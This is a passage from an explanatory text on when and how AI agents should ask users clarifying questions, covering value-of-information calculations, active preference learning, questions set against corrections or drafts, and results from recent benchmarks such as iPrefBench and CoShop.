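eu(D) = p × u(D, G) + (1 − p) × u(D, ¬G)

If the program can only act or do nothing, it should act when the first line exceeds the second. Setting them equal gives the threshold

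p* = h ÷ (h + g)

where h = u(¬A, ¬G) − u(A, ¬G) is the harm of acting when she doesn't want it, and g = u(A, G) − u(¬A, G) is the gain from acting when she does. If an unwanted appointment is three times as bad as a wanted one is good, LookOut should act only when p is above 0.75.

Asking usually does less harm than an unwanted action but is less convenient than a wanted one, so it tends to be the best choice when the agent is unsure whether the user wants the action. The single confidence threshold for acting then becomes two. LookOut does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

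These thresholds should depend on the situation. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted calendar window does more harm, so LookOut needs a higher probability before it acts. If she is in a hurry, going without help is worse, so the threshold is lower. LookOut's users could enter their own utilities and let the program calculate the thresholds, or they could set the thresholds directly, as in Maes and Kozierok's system.

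### The value of an answer

Horvitz's formulas require a utility for asking, but they don't specify how to derive it. It should depend on what the agent would do with the answer. Decision theorists worked this out in the 1960s under the name *value of information*, which is the expected improvement in a decision from hearing the answer, before subtracting the cost of asking.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set out the calculation for agents that use language models. Let b(θ) be the probability that the user wants θ, and U(θ, a) be how well action a would then suit her. The value of acting now is the expected utility of the best available action:

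V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a)

For a question q, each possible answer y has some probability and would change the agent's beliefs from b to b_y. The value of information is the average value of acting after the answer, minus the value of acting now:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q) × V(b_y) − V(b)

The agent calculates this for each question it might ask and subtracts the cost. If the best question still has a positive value, it asks that question, updates its beliefs and repeats the calculation. Otherwise it acts.

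An answer has no value if it wouldn't change what the agent does, however much it reveals about the user. Leaving aside the burden of asking, an answer's value can't be negative, because an agent that updates its beliefs correctly can always keep its original choice.

Suppose the traveller would pay $10 to avoid the wrong seat on her holiday flight, and that reading and answering a question costs her $2 worth of time and attention. If the agent books the aisle with confidence p, its expected loss is $10 × (1 − p). If it asks and she answers correctly, the only loss is the $2. It should therefore ask when p is below 0.8 and book the aisle when p is above it. (If p is below 0.2, it should book the window without asking.)

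Whether the agent should ask depends on how it got the examples of her three work trips. If it drew them at random from her folder, it is 64% confident that she wants the aisle on holiday. Booking the aisle would lose $3.60 on average, so the agent should ask. If they were the next trips on her calendar, it is 87.5% confident. Booking the aisle would then lose only $1.25 on average, so the agent should go ahead.

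| Cost of a wrong seat | Book without asking above | Expected loss at 0.64 | Expected loss at 0.875 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | any confidence | $0.36, so book | $0.125, so book |
| $10 | 0.80 | $3.60, so ask | $1.25, so book |
| $100 | 0.98 | $36, so ask | $12.50, so ask |

How sure an agent should be before it skips a question depends on how much a wrong guess would cost the user. Suppose that asking about her seat costs her $2. On a half-hour flight, the wrong seat might cost her only $1, so the agent shouldn't ask, since even guessing between two seats at random would lose her just 50 cents on average. If she has a bad knee and the flight lasts 14 hours, the wrong seat might cost her $100, and the agent should ask unless it is more than 98% sure.

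The calculations so far assume that she always answers correctly, but she might misread the question, or answer about flights in general without realising that this one is overnight. Suppose her answer is right 90% of the time, whichever seat she wants. An agent that follows it will book the wrong seat one time in ten, which costs $1 on average. This lowers the answer's value from $3.60 to $2.60 when the agent's confidence is 0.64, and from $1.25 to $0.25 when it is 0.875. The agent should still ask in the first case, but the confidence above which it should book without asking falls from 0.8 to 0.7.

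If the agent is already more than 90% sure, her answer has no value in this calculation, because the agent would still think the aisle more likely after she said "window". It still shouldn't overrule her on that basis, because her answer is also an instruction. But the calculation does suggest that when a lot is at stake, the agent should make her less likely to answer mistakenly, for example by telling her that the flight is overnight and showing her the seat map.

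### Leaving the calculation to a language model

Dong and colleagues had language models estimate most of the terms in these formulas:

1. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. For each candidate question, it estimates how likely a user with each of those wishes would be to give each possible answer. The questions are yes-or-no or multiple choice, so there are only a few answers to consider.
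3. It adds each possible answer to the conversation in turn and estimates the probabilities again.
4. The program uses these estimates to calculate how much each question would improve the decision, and compares this with the cost.

The third step prompts the model for new probabilities instead of calculating them with Bayes' rule. If an imagined answer shifts these probabilities too much, the model will overestimate how much asking would reduce its uncertainty, and so how much the question is worth.

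The researchers tested the method on four tasks with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In two guessing games, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals for 1 point, or one of 15 diseases for 10 points. In the third task, it predicted which flight a person would choose after seeing five of their earlier choices, using data from Lin and colleagues. In the fourth, it shopped online based on requests with details removed, such as "buy a t-shirt" when the original request was for a red Adidas t-shirt in medium.

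The alternatives were to ask nothing, ask a fixed number of questions, let the model decide for itself, or ask until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. Dong and colleagues tried several settings for the fixed number and the threshold and compared their method with whichever worked best. Their method did at least as well in 18 of 20 conditions. The best setting changed with the task and the cost of a question, so an agent handling varied requests couldn't rely on a single setting.

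However, the method did badly when the penalty for asking questions was high. This table shows Gemini's total reward across the two guessing games, after subtracting the penalties for its questions.

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (asking nothing) |

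If its probabilities are accurate, an agent following this rule should do at least as well on average as one that never asks. The −0.96 therefore suggests that Gemini's estimates of the answers' value were too high. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably calibrated for animals but less so for diseases, which accounted for most of the reward. They also supplied the candidate questions in advance and assumed that a tenth question bothers a user no more than the first.

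*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tests REVOIR, an agent in which the model writes its own questions and guesses about the user. In a simulated household, REVOIR prepared meals for people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. When given other people's preferences as examples, it satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

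An agent that always asked satisfied only about 50%. Without the examples, REVOIR did about equally well with one-eleventh as many questions, so the examples account for its lead. Information about what other people want can evidently replace many questions. These results come from simulated users and Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model.

Training a model to ask good questions doesn't necessarily teach it when to stop. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a small model to ask for details missing from image requests. During training, the models asked one question per missing detail unless a simulated user lost patience, so they never practised deciding when to stop. When they were allowed to decide, they asked fewer questions, and the share of missing details they recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points.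 The scoring didn't penalise extra questions, so they were stopping too early.

### Asking first or being corrected later

The calculation so far assumes that the traveller can't change a wrong seat. If she can change it for free, the agent could book the aisle seat, tell her, and let her correct it.

Suppose a correction costs her $3 of effort. If she notices every mistake, booking at a confidence of 0.64 costs 0.36 × $3, or $1.08 on average. A question costs $2, so the agent should book. But if she notices only half of its mistakes, each one costs her $6.50 on average (half of $3 for those she corrects, plus half of $10 for those she misses). Booking then costs $2.34, and the agent should ask. The two options break even when she notices about 63% of mistakes. So an agent that relies on corrections needs to make its guesses easy to see, for instance by putting "aisle seat, free to change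 until Friday" at the top of the confirmation.

The agent can also limit what it has to undo. When LookOut couldn't identify the day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the most likely week instead of guessing a day. A booking agent could likewise buy the ticket now and choose the seat later, if the airline allows it.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether agents take corrections into account. They used ambiguous questions such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which could refer to the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. When the first answer was final, one version of REVOIR asked 5.2 questions on average. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, the same version asked 2.4 questions and received 1.2 corrections, and its final answers were slightly better. An agent that kept asking until its uncertainty fell below a set level went from 3.9 questions without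 corrections to a combined 11.9 questions and corrections when users could correct it.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often avoided the choice by listing the actors in every version. With reasoning set above the minimum level, its direct answers scored higher than those of the agents that asked, although the scoring didn't penalise length. An assistant that only provides information can cover several possibilities in one answer, but an agent booking a traveller's seat has to choose one.

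### Why an agent needs both

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk et al., 2026) argues that questions help when the agent knows it is unsure, while corrections help when it is confident but wrong, perhaps because the user's preferences have changed.

Their formal result concerns an agent that carries out T tasks for a user whose preferences change K times. In a fraction γ of the tasks, the agent has too little information to be sure what she wants.

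- If it never asks, its mistakes grow in proportion to γT, because it keeps guessing in the unclear tasks.
- If it asks k questions in each unclear task, and each question divides the remaining possibilities evenly among m answers, those mistakes shrink to the order of γT ÷ mᵏ.
- If it never learns from corrections, a change in her preferences can cause mistakes in proportion to T, because it carries on confidently with the old ones.
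- If it updates its memory after the first mistake following each change, the changes cause at most about K mistakes.

An agent that does both makes on the order of K + γT/mᵏ mistakes. For 100 tasks, 20 of them unclear, with two changes of preference and two yes-or-no questions per unclear task, this comes to 2 + 20/4, or 7. That figure is only a rough guide because the formula ignores constant factors. The formula also leaves out the burden of answering the 40 questions, and it holds only if the user always answers correctly and always objects when something is wrong.

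The argument that corrections are *necessary* also assumes that the agent asks only when its current information leaves it unsure. An agent that expected preferences to change could ask again from time to time. Suppose it is 95% sure that the traveller wants the aisle, and it estimates a 5% chance each month that she has switched to the window. Without new evidence, its confidence falls to 0.81 after three months and 0.77 after four, which is below the 0.8 threshold. It should then ask again, even though nothing has gone wrong.

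Liang and colleagues tested GPT-4o agents with simulated users, both as a robot that fetches and puts away objects and as an online shopping assistant. The agents first learned each user's preferences over a series of tasks, then took a test without help. The researchers then changed the preferences and repeated the process. The table shows the percentage of test tasks each agent got right.

| Agent | Robot, original preferences | Robot, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
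|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

After preferences changed, the robot that could only ask questions did worse than the one with no memory. It had no uncertainty about what its notes said to do, so it rarely asked and kept acting on the old preferences. Learning from corrections alone worked nearly as well as learning from both corrections and questions. But these scores don't count mistakes made while learning, and the robots that could ask made fewer of those early on.

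The choice between questions and corrections is harder with real people, because asking can make corrections less likely. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with an assistant that either did or didn't ask clarifying questions. People who were asked questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they spent less time reviewing the assistant's responses and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke requirements they had stated. They were especially likely to miss errors in the parts of the decision the questions had covered.

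This can change whether a question is worth asking. Suppose the agent gets the date wrong in 5% of bookings, and a wrong date costs the traveller $200 if she misses it. If a question about seats lowers her chance of noticing a wrong date from 80% to 60%, it adds 0.05 × 0.2 × $200, or $2, to the cost of asking. The question now costs $4 in total, more than the $3.60 the answer was worth at a confidence of 0.64.

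### Answers that last, and users who don't want to be asked

A question is also more valuable when the agent can store the answer and use it again. In Liang and colleagues' robot tests, answers remembered from earlier tasks raised success from 32.3% to 54.1%, at least until preferences changed.

A general question can therefore be worth asking even when a question about one trip isn't. At 0.875, the agent shouldn't ask about the traveller's seat on this holiday. But that figure combines a 75% chance that she wants the aisle on every trip with a 25% chance that she has no pattern on holidays. If she has no pattern, always booking the aisle loses $5 per holiday on average, and asking each time would cost only $2. Knowing which is true would save the agent $3 per holiday in a quarter of cases, or $0.75 on average. A $2 question about her holidays in general therefore pays for itself after three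 of them. (It would be worth less if she was going to correct the first wrong seat anyway, because the agent would learn from that.)

The agent may also be able to find the answer itself, for example in emails about last year's holiday. Some missing details are *inferable* from the user's history, and others are *ask-only* because only she can supply them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows how an agent can decide when to stop looking. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the answer is somewhere in her records, and that each search would find it 80% of the time if it is there. The first search succeeds with probability 0.56. If it fails, the chance for the next search drops to 0.25, and then to 0.07, because each failure makes it less likely that the answer is there. In practice, agents seem to find it difficult to recognise when to stop. When agents in *iPrefBench*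 (2026) saw more of a user's history, they asked fewer unnecessary questions but got no better at spotting the details that only the user could supply.

Whether a question is worth asking also depends on what else needs the user's attention. Wang and colleagues model one person supervising several agents, and separate the cost of interrupting her, the time she takes to answer, and the delay while an agent waits. An agent with other work to do may do better to ask early, because it can keep working until she answers. But its question may also hold up a more urgent one from another agent, so an agent needs to consider more than its own task to work out the best time to ask. In simulations with three or four tasks, a method that estimated how pairs of tasks delay each other cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask.

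People also differ in how much they want to be consulted. Suppose a wrong guess about a seat costs the traveller $10. If answering a question costs her 50 cents, the agent should ask unless it is at least 95% sure. If answering costs another traveller $5, the agent should never ask, because even when it is only 50% sure, guessing loses just $5 on average. For someone who likes to confirm choices herself, the cost of a question may even be negative.

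*PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can learn such preferences from how people behave. Simulated users indirectly expressed 31 preferences about working with an agent, including how often it should ask for confirmation and how much initiative it should take. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, did better when they saw an earlier conversation with the user and were told to infer the user's preferences from it. Their average score for matching how the user liked to work rose 18.5%, from 3.28 to 3.88 out of 5, and ratings of the user's experience rose 7.6%. Preferences about initiative generally improved less than preferences about how much the agent should explain. Language models gave all of these ratings, although they agreed fairly well with five volunteers on a sample.

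An agent must also extrapolate from a few examples to learn how much a user minds questions. If she once replies "just pick one", she may dislike all questions, only questions about seats, or being interrupted on a Monday morning.

### When the numbers are wrong

The main weakness of this approach is that it depends on the accuracy of the agent's probabilities and its estimate of the user's costs. Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free because nobody has to tune a confidence threshold, but someone still has to set the costs of a question and a mistake. Dong and colleagues tried question costs from 0.01 to 0.20, while Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used 0.0005 in the household tests, on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1. These costs are at least easier to discuss with a user than a threshold, because she can say whether she would rather answer a question or fix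 a seat.

Small errors usually do little harm. If the agent's memory recorded only the trips where the traveller chose the aisle, the agent's confidence should be 0.78, and asking would save her just 20 cents on average. An agent that wrongly used 0.875 would book without asking, and she would lose that saving. REVOIR also performed well when simulated users brushed off a fifth of its questions with replies such as "I don't remember exactly", even though it did not account for such replies.

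Overconfidence is more expensive. An agent that is 99% sure when it should be 64% sure will never ask about a $10 seat, and will lose an average of $3.60 per booking instead of $2. Because it doesn't ask, it also never gets the answers that would have shown it was overconfident.

The calculation fails when the right explanation isn't among the agent's hypotheses. The agent that was certain the traveller wanted the aisle on the overnight flight to Singapore would calculate that asking her had no value. If it assigned even a 3% probability to her wanting another seat for a reason it hadn't thought of, a $100 mistake would have an expected cost of $3, and it would ask.

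## What should the agent ask?

Once an agent decides that asking is worth the interruption, it has to choose a question. Four rules could explain why the user deleted "Can't wait to see everyone!" from the email to her manager, Dana. The agent could ask the user about emails to Dana, to clients or to friends, and it would learn more from some of these questions than from others. Researchers call this kind of choice *active learning*, because the learner picks what to learn from instead of waiting for examples.

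The usual method comes from robotics. The agent keeps a probability for each reward function the user might have. It shows her the pair of options whose answer it expects to be most informative, updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule, and repeats. It measures its uncertainty as *entropy*, written H, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and something certain has none. The *information gain* of a question q is the agent's uncertainty about the user's preferences ω now, minus its average uncertainty after hearing the answer:

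I(q) = H(ω) − E[H(ω | answer to q)]

Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 45% each to "keep emails to Dana short" and "keep work emails to business", and 5% each to "never claim feelings on the user's behalf" and "only this time". It can show the user two versions of an email, with and without a cheerful ending, and ask which she would send. If the email is to a client, she would drop the ending under two of the rules, which have a combined probability of 50%. Her answer therefore gives the agent one bit of information, reducing its uncertainty from 1.47 bits to 0.47. If the email is to a friend, she would drop the ending only under the "never claim feelings" rule. The agent is already 95% sure of her answer, so asking gives it just 0.29 bits on average.

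### Questions she can answer

These figures assume that she answers reliably. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot learning how fast it should reach for a plate, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. To split the possibilities in half, it asks whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1, but those speeds are too close for anyone to tell apart.

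Many robots at the time chose questions by *volume removal*, which aims to eliminate as many hypotheses about the user's preferences as possible. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question offering two identical options gets the best possible score on this measure. Volume removal had worked in practice only because the software usually failed to find the highest-scoring question.

Information gain avoids this problem, as an equivalent way of writing it shows:

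I(q) = H(answer) − E[H(answer | ω)]

A question is worth how unsure the agent is about the user's answer, minus how unsure she would be herself, given what she wants. If she would pick between two options at random, both terms are one bit and the question is worth nothing. If she answers the question about the client email correctly 90% of the time, it is worth 0.53 bits instead of 1. In the paper's user study, people found questions chosen this way easier than those chosen by volume removal, and the robot learned faster.

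### Information the agent doesn't need

The most informative question may still be useless for the decision at hand. Suppose the user's next email is to a friend. If the agent asks about the client email and she drops the ending, "never claim feelings" rises from 5% to only 10%. The agent will keep the ending for her friend whatever she answers, so this question has no value for the email it is writing. The question about the friend carries less than a third of the information, but it could change what the agent does. If a wrong ending costs her $10, the answer is worth 50 cents. (That is still less than the $2 it costs to ask.)

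*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by changing what the agent tries to learn. Many reward functions lead to the same behaviour, so a robot wastes questions trying to tell them all apart. For each possible answer to a question, the method takes pairs of reward functions that would still be plausible and scores how similarly they rate the situations the robot will face. The robot then asks the question with the highest expected score. Preferences learned this way transferred to new settings up to 85% better than those learned by choosing questions for information gain.

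*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an agent that chooses questions only to gain information may try to measure precisely how bad something is when it already knows to avoid it. For example, a booking agent might ask a traveller how much she would dislike a middle seat next to the toilets. But information gain is a reasonable default when an agent doesn't know which tasks are coming. It did better overall than two other common criteria in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026).

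### Finding the gaps

The user's earlier examples can also mislead the agent about what it still needs to learn. Someone showing a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may steer carefully around a laptop but forget about the person sitting beside it. If the robot treats this oversight as a preference, it will conclude that the user doesn't mind hot coffee near people, and will have to use its first few questions to correct that mistake.

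*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from a method that detects which features a person neglected in a demonstration. The robot keeps what it learned about the features the person attended to, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant objects, such as an apple on the table, don't matter. When it then chooses questions by information gain, it asks about the neglected features, because those are what it is now unsure about. It can also explain what it is unsure about and ask the person to concentrate on that. In simulations, correcting the robot's starting beliefs in this way improved its performance by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard active learning.

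Merker and colleagues then had 12 people try all four combinations of corrected or uncorrected starting beliefs, with or without explanations. For each combination, participants answered ten questions on a task where the robot had too little information about the laptop and ten on one where it had too little about the person. Correcting the starting beliefs and adding explanations each significantly improved what the robot learned, and each helped more when combined with the other. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the participants' workload.

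However, participants didn't significantly prefer having explanations, and one wasn't sure how much weight to give the named feature relative to the others. The simulations suggest that this is a real problem. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, explained questions helped at first but then made the robot's estimates worse, because they taught it nothing about how to balance that feature against the others. The study also gave participants their objectives and told the robot which feature it was missing, so it shows that questions about the right feature help, but it didn't test whether the robot could identify that feature itself.

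With a new user, the agent has no demonstrations to check for gaps. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models*, give the example of two people who ask what to do about a headache. One is pregnant and should avoid ibuprofen, and the other is running a marathon tomorrow and wants it. The paper's test tasks had 20 to 30 features that someone might care about, such as reassurance or technical detail, but each simulated user cared about only two to four.

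Their system, Pep, first learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. It then asks a new user five questions, chosen for what her answers would reveal about her whole profile. For example, Pep asks about formal definitions next if she dislikes a conversational tone, and about humour if she likes one. This table shows how well the resulting responses suited users, averaged over four kinds of task. A generic response scores 0, and one written with the user's full profile scores 100.

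| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted to ask informative questions | 25.3 |
| The same model, trained by reinforcement learning | 68.5 |
| No questions, assuming average preferences | 75.5 |
| Pep | 80.8 |

Assuming that every user has average preferences worked better than using a model trained to ask questions. On mathematics problems, the trained model asked everyone the same questions, whatever they answered. Pep does better than the average-user assumption mostly because it models how preferences go together. Choosing questions cleverly rather than at random reduced the number needed by only about one.

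### Forms of question

So far the agent has mostly asked the user to choose between two options, but it can also put its questions in other forms.

| Form | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between options | "The aisle, or a window seat for $30 less?" | Shows how she weighs one thing against another | Covers one case |
| Yes or no | "Do you like the aisle on holiday too?" | Quick, and covers many trips | Leaves out her exceptions |
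| Open question | "What matters to you in a seat?" | Can reveal something the agent hadn't considered | Takes effort, and she may forget things |
| Proposed rule | "Aisle on work trips only?" | Can settle the scope at once | Easy to approve without thinking |

An agent can calculate the information gain of the first two fairly easily, because each has only a few possible answers. An open question is harder to value, but it is the only one of the four that invites her to mention a preference the agent hasn't thought of, such as liking the window on overnight flights.

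In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) had a language model write its own questions, an approach they call *generative active task elicitation*, and compared several forms of question. They recruited 388 participants for three tasks: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses. Each participant spent up to five minutes either answering GPT-4's questions or using an older method. GPT-4 then predicted their judgments on new cases, such as 16 articles or 54 email addresses.

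The model asked some people open questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and gave a third group invented examples to judge. The older methods had people write a description of their preferences or, for articles only, judge real examples from a large collection. Li and colleagues scored each method on how much it improved GPT-4's predictions and how quickly. Open questions did better than all the older methods on articles and email addresses, and about as well as written descriptions on the topic of stealing bread. By the end of the five minutes their lead was less clear, so part of the advantage was speed. People generally found answering the model less demanding than writing a description, especially when they only had to judge examples or answer yes or no.

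Written descriptions did badly partly because people don't know their own rules. One participant wrote that "an email address should finish with .com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in .edu. People who described their taste in articles rated how completely they had covered it, giving an average of 5.3 out of 7 at first and 3.9 after seeing the test articles.

A model can also ask good questions but stay on one topic too long. Mixtral, a smaller model, learned that one participant loved post-apocalyptic fiction and asked about little else for more than ten turns. When the participant begged to talk about running instead, it asked about articles on running as preparation for emergencies. An agent that maximised information gain would have changed the subject much sooner.

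The study didn't test proposed rules, though concrete guesses had worked well for Turvy. The writing assistant in *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) similarly shows each question with the answer it expects, and the user replies "ok" or corrects the answer.

Approving a proposed rule takes almost no effort, so "ok" is weak evidence that the rule is right. Suppose the agent is 64% sure of a rule and proposes it. If the user always checks, her approval settles the matter. If she approves without reading half the time, her approval raises the agent's confidence only to 78% (0.64 ÷ 0.82). A correction would be much stronger evidence, because people rarely correct something by accident.

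### When she doesn't know what she wants

All of these methods assume that the user has a preference to report. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that she often doesn't. Someone buying her first hiking boots can give her size and budget, but if she has never heard of lug depth (how deep the tread is), she can't say what depth she wants. She may still care a great deal about it once she is on a muddy slope.

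A distinction borrowed from economics separates three kinds of features. People can state a preference about *search* features, such as price, as soon as someone asks. For *experience* features, such as neckline, they need to see some options first. For *credence* features, such as fabric, they need an explanation. Which features fall into which group depends on the person.

Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. Participants then gave a preference 85% of the time after examples and 75% of the time after explanations. These figures are encouraging but generous, since any written answer counted and people may write something just to be polite.

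Their benchmark, CoShop, has agents help simulated shoppers who have this kind of partial knowledge. An agent talks with the shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue, and recommends five items. The shopper picks one using only the preferences she has formed by then, and the agent succeeds if she picks the item she would want with full knowledge. There are 100 shoppers in each category.

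| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

The main difficulty was drawing out shoppers' preferences rather than finding the items. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received the shopper's full preferences at the start, and 27.6% when it had to draw them out. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% with shoppers who could answer any question, and 27.7% with shoppers who sometimes needed examples or explanations. These models, which are no longer the newest, asked plenty of questions and showed examples, but none volunteered explanations of technical features. GPT-5.2 used about a fifth of its questions to confirm things shoppers had already made clear.

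When the models did show examples, they tended to describe the features the shopper had already mentioned. Saracay and colleagues replaced these descriptions with full catalogue entries, and GPT-4.1 mini's average accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. So an agent can help someone form preferences by telling her more about the examples it shows her.

### Does asking change the answer?

If people form preferences during the conversation, an agent can influence what they end up wanting. A traveller who has never thought about seats might choose the aisle if told that it is easier to get up, or the window if told that nobody will climb over her while she sleeps. Both explanations are true, but if the agent gives only one, the choice it records will partly reflect its own opinion.

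Li and colleagues looked for this effect and didn't find it. People who had answered the model's questions judged the test cases much as people who had written descriptions did. But the study compared the share of each group that answered yes, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out. The model's questions were also meant only to learn what people thought, so the result may not apply to an airline's agent, whose questions could also be meant to sell seats.

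CoShop can't detect this influence either. Each simulated shopper's true preferences come from an item that a real person bought or rated highly, and the agent can't change them. The benchmark therefore always treats helping a shopper discover what she wants as good, and it can't represent an agent talking her into something.

Explanations are still useful, because a traveller who knows nothing about seats isn't better off choosing at random. But the agent should give her the considerations on both sides and treat her preference as tentative until she makes the same choice without prompting.

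### Questions or a draft

The agent could also skip the questions and show the user a draft. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, offer a simple model of how many questions should come first. A task has n yes-or-no details. Users belong to one of two types with opposite tastes, but each user departs from her type on any given detail with probability p. The agent asks about k details, guesses the rest, and gets B of them wrong. Her utility is

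U = n − k − B

so answering a question costs her as much as one wrong detail. For a task with ten details, the formula gives these averages:

| Users | No questions | One question | Two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly divided, p = 0.1 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Evenly divided, p = 0.4 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| 90% of one type, p = 0.1 | 8.2 | 7.4 | 7.0 |

In the first row, the agent can usually infer the user's type from a single answer, and so most of her other tastes. In the second, people depart from their type so often that one answer reveals little about their other tastes. In the third, the agent does best on average by assuming that everyone belongs to the majority, but majority users then score 9 and minority users score 1. Asking two questions would raise the minority's score to 6.0 and lower the majority's to 7.1.

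Park and colleagues found a similar trade-off in 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. When they treated each question as 0.3 times as bad as a wrong guess, asking four questions gave the highest average utility. The more weight they gave to the worst-off users, the more questions were worth asking, up to all ten.

The model ends with the draft, but it is easy to extend to a user who then fixes every mistake. When users are evenly divided and p is 0.1, an immediate draft has five mistakes on average, and a draft after one question has 1.6. Answering the question therefore saves the user effort unless it is more work than fixing 3.4 mistakes. When 90% of users are of one type, the question only reduces the average from 1.8 mistakes to 1.6, so for most people it is less work to just revise the draft.

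A minority user would find nine mistakes in that draft, but she doesn't have to correct each one if the agent learns from the first few. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, the assistant decides at each turn whether to ask a question, show a draft or finish. When it shows a draft, the user names the most important thing that is wrong or missing. This lets her raise problems the agent wouldn't have known to ask about.

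Drafts also suit preferences that people recognise only when they see the options. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), a study of how people hand over long tasks to AI, suggests fitting the draft to whatever is unclear. For a literature review, the agent might list papers for the user to star or delete, with comments where it is unsure. A booking agent could hold a seat and show it to the traveller on the seat map before paying.

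## Do current assistants ask when they need to?

Choosing good questions only helps if the agent detects that something is missing. *iPrefBench*, built by researchers at Ohio State University and Apple, is the most direct test of whether current agents do this. It simulates the iPhone of a fictional owner, Jordan Avery, whose 26 apps hold a consistent record of meals, trips, payments and messages. The agent receives this record as a log of 3,051 events, followed by one of 130 requests, each of which leaves something out. It uses the apps by tapping and typing, and can message Avery at any point. A language model writes Avery's replies.

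Every missing detail is either inferable from the log or ask-only. If Avery says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the log shows which restaurant, but only Avery knows the time and the number of people. When the evidence for an inferable detail was weak or mixed, reviewers edited the log until the evidence was clear. Where possible, they also gave ask-only details values that differed from the app's defaults, to make a lucky guess unlikely.

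The test therefore contains only clear cases. None resembles the traveller's three work trips, which make a preference for an aisle seat on holiday likely but not certain. Sorting Avery's details into the two groups should be easier than deciding what to do about the traveller's seat.

Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven models tested, completed 91.6% of the required actions but got everything right in only 47.7% of tasks. A task has five criteria on average, and missing any one of them fails the task. Most of Opus's misses concerned what Avery wanted, and relatively few concerned operating the apps. An agent that never asked anything but was otherwise perfect would score at least 41.5%, because 54 of the 130 tasks contain no detail that it could learn only by asking.

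In the table below, recall is the share of ask-only details that the agent asked about. Precision is the share of its requests for information that covered a new ask-only detail. Precision falls when the agent asks for something in the log, something irrelevant, or something it had already asked about.

| Model | Actions completed | Tasks fully right | Inferable details right | Ask-only details right | Recall | Precision |
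|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% | 47.7% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 39.2% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 36.2% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 36.2% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 77.6% | 31.5% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6% | 30.0% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
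| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5% | 26.2% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 70.6% |

Opus asked about 44% of the details it could learn only by asking, and about a third of its requests were unnecessary. The other models asked about roughly a quarter of these details or fewer. Gemini 3.7 Flash sent Avery just 11 messages in 130 tasks. Nearly all the models' messages were specific and easy to answer. The models also sometimes guessed correctly. Kimi K3 asked about 16% of these details but got about 39% of them right.

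### Four ways to get a detail wrong

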